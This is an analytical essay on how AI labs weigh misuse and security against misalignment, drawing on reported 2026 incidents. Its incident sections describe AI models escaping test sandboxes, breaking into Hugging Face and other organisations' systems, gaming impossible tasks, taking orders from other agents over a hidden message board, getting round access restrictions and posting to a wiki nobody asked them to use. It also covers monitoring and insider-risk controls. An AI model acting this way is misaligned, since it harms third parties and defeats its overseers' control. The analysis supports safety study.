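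Fixing the environments made commercial sense as well as addressing misaligned behaviour, because a model learns less from a broken task. Still, the freeze shows that Anthropic did not neglect the risks from its own models that spring while defending against spies. It took people and time from other work for both. We can't tell which effort took more staff time without knowing how many people worked on the environments and for how long.

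### Choosing the research that works

A research team can also change its priorities because it has changed its mind about which methods are useful. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team now tests its ideas on measurable tasks related to safety problems in current models. He was influenced partly by research from Anthropic's interpretability team into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

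Nanda presented the pivot as a question of how interpretability work can make a difference. A team can change its methods this way without changing its view of which danger matters most, and the change would not show up in a count of interpretability researchers. Threat models may still influence such a decision indirectly, since a team that expected dangerous models to be decades away would have less reason to focus on current ones.

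It is sensible for any one team to choose questions it can test now, but this can leave the hardest questions unstudied, as happened with fire research in Eden's history. If every interpretability team favours problems it can test on current models, companies may get useful tools but make little progress on proving that a model's aims are sound.

### Measuring compute

Compute is scarce and companies can meter it, so it should be a cleaner measure of priorities than job titles. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed publishing how the company divides its compute and gave a first set of figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the main result, that safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development between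 13 and 20 July.

A single week is a short sample, and one large experiment could noticeably change the share. The figure also depends on staff labelling their work correctly, which is difficult when an experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

Compute is a poor guide to how a company balances threat models, because defending against outside adversaries and working on alignment need very different amounts of it. Restricting access to weights takes engineers' time but hardly any chips. Filters on customers' requests use chips, but only while serving customers, so a measure of research compute presumably excludes them. It may also exclude monitoring of a company's own agents, which adds to OpenAI's running costs. Alignment experiments often involve training models, so they are counted in full. A company could therefore spend most of its safety money on defending against outside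 adversaries and still report that most of its safety compute went to alignment.

### A model with an assumed 5 per cent

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, published in November, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models what more compute for safety research might achieve. He imagines a lab that divides its compute between research to make models more capable, safety research and customers. His baseline assumes that 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers.

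In Gan's model, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts. Gan assumes that this path carries a 75 per cent chance of permanent loss of control, a figure borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>. An *S* of 0.69 would halve the danger.

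More compute produces knowledge faster, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning would happen without any dedicated compute, for example because staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, *s*. The speed of learning, compared with the baseline, is therefore:

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

If the lab doubles safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent, learning increases by only about a fifth (½ + ½ × 1.41 ≈ 1.21).

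Gan then asks whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers lets capability research continue at full speed. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8 per cent this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Using more of that compute early cuts it to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows. Taking the compute from capability research instead also gives safety researchers more time. Halving capability research's share would delay the endpoint by about four months, and customers would wait longer for better models.

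Whether a lab should take compute for extra safety work from capability research or from customers depends partly on how much capability research already uses. In Gan's baseline, a lab should move some compute away from capability research once that research's share passes about 64 per cent, however much customers could use. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73 per cent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore argues that Anthropic should free compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. He acknowledges that the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower than 64 per cent.

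These results follow from the assumptions and don't estimate the real chance of disaster. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same early spending cuts it to 14 per cent. Even so, if Gan is roughly right about how knowledge accumulates, a company that waits for good tests before it invests in work on misalignment will miss the period when safety compute does the most good.

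Gan's model can't be used to decide which threat deserves the compute. He treats the danger as misalignment and includes no separate share of compute for weight security or filters, so he compares safety with speed and sales but doesn't compare different kinds of safety.

Gan's 5 per cent is a share of all the lab's compute, whereas Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of research compute only. In Gan's baseline, research of both kinds takes 55 per cent of the total, so safety gets 5/55, or about 9 per cent, of research compute. If research also took 55 per cent of Anthropic's compute, its 6 per cent would be 3.3 per cent of the total. Even if research took 73 per cent, the figure would be 4.4 per cent. The measured week is therefore some evidence that Gan's assumption is generous.

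Anthropic could not easily supply better figures quickly. According to its filing, it runs its compute as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The White House accord of September 2026 does not specify how much compute should go to safety. Even a stated share would mean little without regular reports on who used the chips and for what, as OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team, which it reportedly did not keep, shows.

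## What the 2026 incidents showed had gone unwatched

Unlike spending figures, incidents can sometimes show which dangers a company has failed to watch, because investigators have to establish what the company was monitoring at the time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies already monitored models for misaligned behaviour, but they had concentrated on training runs and their staff's coding agents, and had largely left out these tests. Anthropic also found that its filters against biological weapons had missed a large group of contractors for eleven months, although it had treated such weapons as a leading danger since 2023.

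### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI turned off some safeguards because a model that refuses to attack will score badly however skilled it is. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some of the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

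The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another on an improvised message board. This kind of cheating is specification gaming, a form of misalignment. In its written reasoning, one model noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, then went ahead after another model posted an instruction to go. Others refused to join in and called the activity unethical.

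Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring raised an alert about the company's own network on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day, nine days after the break-in began.

### A security incident, then an alignment problem

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July under the heading "Security" and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Most of the post covered what AI models can now do to computer systems and how defenders should prepare. OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models to find their own weaknesses first. In one sentence near the end of its list of actions, OpenAI said the incident pointed to a need for stronger alignment, along with better protections and monitoring during tests.

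Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives outside OpenAI wanted more detail about the model's behaviour, including how it had rationalised what it did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment. The company had also divided the investigation among outside experts.

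| | Security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside help | CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped to check what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, assessed the models' behaviour and published their own report |
| Main lesson | A sophisticated cyberattack no longer needs constant human direction, and criminals may soon use groups of AI agents | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and models that persisted with impossible tasks turned to forbidden methods |
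| Main remedies | Stronger isolation, several independent barriers, continual automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Rewards for stopping safely or reporting a broken task, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents |

CrowdStrike was involved from the early days of the response, whereas OpenAI first mentioned METR and Redwood in an update to its post on 29 July. This order is weak evidence about OpenAI's threat model. It could mean that the company first thought of the event as an intrusion and only later asked why its models had behaved that way, but any company would want to stop a break-in and warn the victims before it spent weeks studying the models' reasoning.

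The security chapter is better evidence. In it, OpenAI treats its own models' conduct partly as a preview of what human attackers will do, and predicts that attackers will refine these methods and use them against businesses. The prediction is reasonable, but it shows how easily one incident can support either threat model. Security staff could conclude from that chapter that the company needs better defences against hackers, while alignment researchers could conclude from the next one that it needs to change how it trains models.

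By late August, OpenAI had made misalignment much more prominent in its public account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report, called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control and described four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

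### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before the July break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the models were leaving one another messages, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

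On 4 July, the models' activity crashed a shared service. Investigators found that the models had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, removed the exposed credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet a day later.

The responders found the flaw and closed it, as security engineers normally do. Someone more worried about misaligned models might have asked why the models kept attacking the service and whether they would look for another way in after the repair. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. Like Federal Reserve officials before the financial crisis, people at OpenAI had most of the relevant facts, but nobody put them together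 in time.

Professional background is only one possible reason. OpenAI's report doesn't describe the responders' careers, and an alignment researcher on call at night might have made the same decision with the same information. OpenAI also points out that the signals look clearer in hindsight. A large research company sees many odd results, most of them probably harmless.

The company is treating the failure largely as one of procedure. It admitted that behaviour like this does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is therefore writing rules on which signs of misalignment staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This is close to the remedy Ocasio's theory implies, since the rules change who hears about a problem without changing anyone's training.

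### Why nobody was monitoring the test

OpenAI was already addressing misaligned models before July. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, discussed a candid report that month in which the company described taking a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. OpenAI had also invested heavily in tools that check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) for signs of deception or sabotage. These tools covered many of the largest training runs and a significant majority of staff use of coding agents, but not the tests in this incident.

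OpenAI said it had considered internal use and the largest training runs the highest-risk work because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Its threat model therefore covered misalignment, but focused on models the company had deliberately given such access.

A test of hacking ability comes from the misuse threat model, in which a criminal uses the AI as a tool. Testers who think this way have less reason to ask what the AI might do by itself. If the testers at OpenAI did, that would help explain why a highly skilled model with few safeguards got less supervision than an employee's coding assistant.

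Constantin reports a simpler explanation from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the company was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's later behaviour fits this explanation well, since the company moved staff and compute to security, monitoring and alignment within weeks of the models demonstrating their ability.

But the models had demonstrated much of this ability before the break-in. They had reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service by early July. If senior leaders still underestimated them, they either had not heard about these events or had not seen what the events implied, so poor communication was part of the cause. OpenAI was also running ExploitGym because it didn't know the limits of the models' abilities, and that uncertainty was a reason to watch the test closely.

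The two explanations also reinforce each other. A company that expects its sandbox to contain a model has little reason to monitor the model inside it, and without monitoring, the company is slower to find out if the sandbox fails.

Cost may also have mattered. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model runs it monitors. That expense gives a company a reason to monitor only the work it considers riskiest. OpenAI has not said that it left out these tests to save money, so this is a guess.

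OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That test slightly favors the system, because the company improved it using lessons from the incident. Still, some of the models wrote openly about attacking a third party and whether they were allowed to, so an older monitor might well have detected this if one had been running.

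### Anthropic looks for incidents of its own

Anthropic began a large review of its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

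Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but its search missed some in which the models also had internet access. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

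Members of Congress had meanwhile asked Anthropic for more information, and in a follow-up letter the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered. These included whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones and whether anyone had warned it of the risk. The fourth incident showed that the three were not the only ones. The question about warnings matters more for judging the company's threat model, because the answer would help show whether Anthropic ignored the risk or failed to foresee it.

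### What a configuration error can explain

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by one outside partner. The partner had meant to keep the tests offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A configuration error therefore explains these incidents much better than it explains the Hugging Face incident, in which the models had to defeat working barriers.

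The same sort of error affected OpenAI. In a later post on outside testing, OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular, one of its testing partners, had let models reach the public internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Mistakes like this can happen regardless of which risks a lab's leaders worry about.

However, a configuration error explains how Claude got online but not what it did there. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs of a real network in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to pass a narrow test.

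A separate incident helps distinguish the two kinds of cause. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured network was not the cause.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on where such recklessness might come from. It trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better. This supports the idea that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, though faulty tasks were far more concentrated in the experiment than in normal training. Anthropic doesn't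 believe cheating was the only cause, and it has an interest in the finding because it had spent heavily on repairing such tasks that spring.

The error also does not explain why the incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic admitted that its company-wide security drive in April had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

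The omission makes sense if Anthropic was thinking mainly of itself as the target, since the drive had focused on the company's own systems. It did not cover a test on a partner's computers, where the systems at risk belonged to third parties. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. That is probably right, but if so, better internal security would not have prevented them.

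In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or payment. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents. But some cases came from the company's own use of Claude, which suggests the problem extended beyond badly configured tests.

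### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges.

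Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the people covered by Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. The immediate cause was another configuration error. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the records that might have revealed the gap.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 440 from contractors. All but 62 of the contractor transcripts came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes.

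Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The evidence is fairly reassuring, but the company acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer. Their questions would have looked like ordinary work, and staff read only a sample of the red-teaming transcripts.

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

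Anthropic was founded by alignment researchers, but it had also considered misuse. Its February 2026 Risk Report includes two separate threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The company had identified the harm, the people who might cause it and the safeguard that should stop them. But it later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

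The threat model mainly covered customers and thieves, which left out contractors. Contractors helped train and test the models, which may be why nobody thought of them as possible attackers. They were an insider risk, and the most likely danger was that they would misuse the model rather than steal it. A company can therefore put a great deal of work into both misalignment and misuse and still miss a group of people it doesn't associate with either.

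### Incidents with no category

How a company classifies incidents also affects what it tells the public. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

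The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points to a gap in the rules. The European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and thousands of messages on an abandoned wiki don't clearly count as either. The episode was still evidence of misalignment, because the models were writing to a website that nobody had asked them to use. A company that records only breaches and serious harm will miss many of the smaller events that could warn it about a model's behaviour.

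The lack of a category doesn't fully excuse OpenAI's silence. Reuters reported, according to The Next Web, that the company's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. They could have disclosed it even without a legal duty, and they had commercial reasons not to publicize another failure so soon after the one involving Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its misalignment reporting framework on 16 September, along with six reports on events from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. That process may matter more than the public one, since the team that saw the message board in late May needed a reliable way to tell the people running the tests.

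### Pauses, monitors and a fifth more compute

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Constantin reports that safety lead Mia Glaese said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

It also extended its monitoring to the kind of work that had gone unwatched. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Detectors inside the model check its activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff together. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was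 false. Alerting all three groups should make it harder for one of them to treat a misaligned model as a routine network fault.

Constantin described the roughly 20 per cent compute overhead of monitoring as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the figure applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would add about 5 per cent to the total (20 per cent of 25 per cent). That would still be considerable, since it matches the share that Gan's model assumes for all safety research.

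OpenAI had other reasons for these changes besides the breach. According to Axios, the company insists they were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The three reasons arose within the same few weeks, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

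The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would make some of this permanent. OpenAI has already said that its safeguards for Astra must detect and contain misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a real-time system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and it held back some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It asked outside testers to verify before every run that the test is sealed, and to state clearly what the model may and may not do. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because models often look for workarounds when it isn't. This security rule is based on alignment research and addresses the impossible tasks that contributed to OpenAI's incident.

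### From "very low" to "low"

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that the recent incidents had made it less certain. It also revised its February assessment of biological risk from "very low" to "low" because of the filter gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that two of the four threat models had become more serious but neither had risen above "low".

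These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft report with access to internal messages and documents. Claude reported that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models. An eleven-month failure of a working safeguard and a general loss of confidence about misalignment each moved a rating by one step, so the scale is too coarse to show which problem Anthropic considered worse.

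Most news coverage led with the misalignment rating, although The Next Web considered the filter gap the most serious thing in the report. Journalists and readers have threat models too, and if they reward a company for attention to one danger, its managers may learn to talk more about it.

The number of failures a company discloses is a poor measure of how well it watches for them, because a company that never searched its contractors' chats would have no gap to report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credited Anthropic with voluntarily revealing alarming information, and The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

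Outsiders also played a large part in uncovering these problems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced it, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR, and it learned from a tip that contractors had access to Mythos Preview. After finding the filter gap, the company said there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

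## Where the two kinds of protection help each other and where they conflict

Some measures protect an AI lab against both people and its own models, especially those that limit what any person or model on its systems can access. A lab that can't tell where its next failure will come from has good reason to invest in them. If most protection worked this way, the dominant threat model would matter much less, because a lab that feared only spies would also become safer from its own models. But these measures don't change a model's aims, and some ways of making a model more obedient also make it more useful to a malicious user.

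### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued that the field should stop dividing risks into misuse and misalignment. While AI systems are tools, it is fairly easy to distinguish a person misusing one from a system going wrong. Once they are agents, misusing one mostly means giving it a harmful goal and leaving it to work alone, and it may then behave just like an agent that developed the same goal by itself. The two cases differ only in where the goal came from, and Ngo doubted that this was the right basis for sorting threat models.

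He gave several technical parallels. Monitoring models requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring users. A deceptively aligned model that one day changes its behaviour resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training, and detecting them poses a similar problem. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, since both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad.

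Ngo thought an actor's power mattered more for governance than whether it was a person or a machine. Someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons will want companies to keep model weights private, while someone worried about states making them may want the weights released, because militaries will have capable models anyway and openly available ones could help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military uses throughout its forces.

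Ngo proposed thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Defenders would often not need to know which members were in charge. Anthropic has adopted something close to this idea in its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. A passage reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) ranks a takeover by AI systems, or by a group of people using AI ("including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself"), among the most catastrophic outcomes.

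*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* criticizes a similar division for another reason. "Accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Neither word fits people who knowingly accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, as an executive might by rushing out a poorly understood model.

The older categories are still in use. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on ways that AI could lead to disaster, lists catastrophic misuse, misalignment and concentration of power as separate families that can overlap.

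### Why the cause still matters

A company can prevent the harm at the first step, which Ngo played down. If a customer tells a model to attack a hospital, the company can close the account and keep serving everyone else. If training gave the model a tendency to attack, closing one account achieves very little, because every copy has the same tendency. Retraining the model doesn't stop a thief, who can retrain a stolen copy. Locking the server doesn't change the model's aims, so the model may still do damage with whatever it can reach inside.

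The break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. During the attack, Hugging Face needed to close the same holes whether a criminal or a badly supervised test had set the models going. Afterwards, the cause mattered a great deal. OpenAI changed how it rewards models in training, which would have made little sense if a criminal customer had been responsible. Ngo's argument therefore applies well to detection and emergency response, but much less well to repair. A lab can use one budget to spot trouble, but it has to pay separately for people who can trace a model's behaviour to its training and people who can trace an attack to a criminal group.

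### What weight security, logs and access limits share

A company that makes its weights hard for spies to copy also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to outside machines. This would help prevent Ngo's scenario of a lone server in the Bahamas, but not sabotage by a model that stays on the company's machines and writes the company's code.

Weight security also benefits alignment, though less obviously. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the position of its designers, and can use the designers' techniques to give it new aims. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to support spending on defenses against espionage, even if they consider espionage the lesser danger.

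Activity logs also serve both purposes, but only if the company records the right activity and someone reviews it with both dangers in mind. A log of customers' requests contains nothing about an agent that staff use to write code. OpenAI's security tools detected its models' suspicious scanning before the Hugging Face break-in, but the responders treated it as a problem they could contain. Protections that share a system can also fail together. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that turned off the biological-weapons filters also turned off the relevant records.

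Limits on what a model can access protect against both human misuse and a misaligned model. An agent with no access to the customer database can't leak it, whether a criminal ordered the leak or the agent planned it itself. Limits on who may use the model, such as identity checks on customers, protect against misuse but do almost nothing about a misaligned model.

These limits tend to loosen over time. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies the security term "privilege creep" to AI. Employees collect access rights as they move between roles because nobody cancels the old ones, and an AI system could do the same. It might also persuade a manager that it needs more access to finish its work. That may be true, since an agent with very little access is of little use. Tight limits therefore reduce productivity as well as requiring security staff, so commercial pressure works against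 them whichever danger they address.

All three measures reduce the opportunity to do harm. Because they don't depend on anyone's motives, they can cover both dangers but can't correct a model's motives.

### Treating the model as an insider

A security department that thinks only about people may never apply its access limits to AI agents. Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, raised this problem in a January 2025 RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. They complained that security practitioners were mostly not thinking about AI and AI experts were mostly not thinking about insiders. They defined an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argued that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person".

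In their longer paper, Martin and Mercer divide protection against human insiders into three parts: measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting; measures taken afterwards, such as continuous monitoring and confidential ways for colleagues to report concerns; and foundations that support both, such as governance and workplace culture. Vetting has rough equivalents for AI. A developer's published description of a model can serve as its CV, and a public body could keep something like a criminal record of models' past misconduct. Models are easier to vet than people in one respect, because they can take large numbers of automated tests quickly without tiring.

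Most known human insiders turned harmful only after they joined. A model can likewise pass its checks and then change, for example after an update or because well-meaning staff have gradually rewritten its instructions. Labs therefore have good reason to keep paying for monitoring after a launch, when managers may feel that the safety work is finished.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, applies the idea to the US government. It reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. Official US definitions already include harm an insider does "unwittingly", so a security officer can act without first deciding whether a model has its own aims. This avoids some of the difficulty AI companies had in writing thresholds for misalignment.

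But most existing rules define an insider as a person, so the programmes built on them may not cover models. This matters because the Pentagon has AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if both fail. They also want the government to decide in advance which behaviour would make a model lose its access, and who would revoke it.

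Security staff can contribute a lot here because they have long experience of granting access in stages, withdrawing it quickly and investigating people whom the organisation still needs. They also tend to have budgets and the authority to say no, which many alignment teams lack.

But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Dismissing a dishonest employee removes the problem, but a company that shuts down one misbehaving agent may still be running thousands of copies with the same flaw, and may be training a successor in the same way. The threat of prison deters some people, but nobody knows how to hold a model accountable in a comparable way. *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, argues that AI agents upset all four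 assumptions that traditional programmes made about insiders: a known identity, observable patterns of behaviour, clear accountability and definable intent.

The framing also starts from authorised access, so it draws attention to the models an organisation has chosen to trust. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 had a similar bias and missed sandboxed models that were supposed to have hardly any access.

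Its largest omission is why a model acts as it does. Martin and Mercer admit that no science of AI psychology matches the century of research on human behaviour, and that even for people, practitioners still lack reliable early signs of an insider. An organisation can manage a human insider without such a science because it didn't create the person's character, but an AI company trained its model and can sometimes find and fix the cause of its behaviour. Anthropic's experiment after its own incidents suggested that training tasks which reward cheating can make a model reckless. Revoking the model's access alone would have left those tasks in place to train the next model.

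### When an obedient model obeys the wrong person

Insider controls and alignment research at least don't get in each other's way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment itself may increase another danger. They are writing about future systems that surpass people at practically all intellectual work, and they call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. In outline, the argument has four premises:

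1. A person who wants to cause a catastrophe with such a system needs it to carry out a long plan reliably. A system that pursues other aims is a poor instrument.
2. Alignment techniques make systems follow people's wishes more reliably. Training a model to be helpful and honest, for example, also makes its answers more useful to an attacker.
3. Some of the people who can direct the system will have harmful aims. They might be users, designers, a government that coerces the designers, or thieves.
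4. Nobody has a dependable way to stop all of these people. Users keep finding jailbreaks, and anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply remove its safety training.

It follows that techniques which make an AI takeover less likely plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests and count this as alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that such training acts as a counterweight, but they answer that a model with no training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. That is probably true, but no company would sell such a model. In practice, companies choose between ways of aligning a useful model, and some may produce much less conflict than others.

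They also argue that the conflict is not inevitable, and discuss several ways a developer might reduce one danger without increasing the other.

| Way out | How it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Align the system with everyone's interests | It would have no outsiders to harm | Whoever controls the system can retrain it to serve a narrower group |
| Align it only partly | It might be safe enough not to take over, yet too unreliable for a long malicious plan | It might still carry out one catastrophic act |
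| Fix its goals at one moment (static alignment) | Its controllers could not redirect it whenever they changed their minds | Its goals may drift away from what people want |
| Give it goals with limits in time and scope | It would have less reason to gather power | Developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals |
| Make it robust to hostile inputs | Jailbreaks would fail | If its goals were badly chosen, they would be harder to change |
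| Train it to resist misuse | A very capable system would usually succeed | It might also resist legitimate correction |
| Improve governance, for example through outside risk assessments and less racing | Both dangers would fall together | Nobody can predict how well governments will do it |

These exceptions weaken the argument considerably, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off that needs empirical study rather than a strict dilemma. They see most promise in robustness, methods that limit what an untrusted model can do, and especially governance. But the technical exceptions depend on who has the weights, because a thief who can retrain the model can undo an inclusive set of goals or trained resistance to misuse. A company that relies on either therefore also needs good weight security.

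### An experiment on obedience

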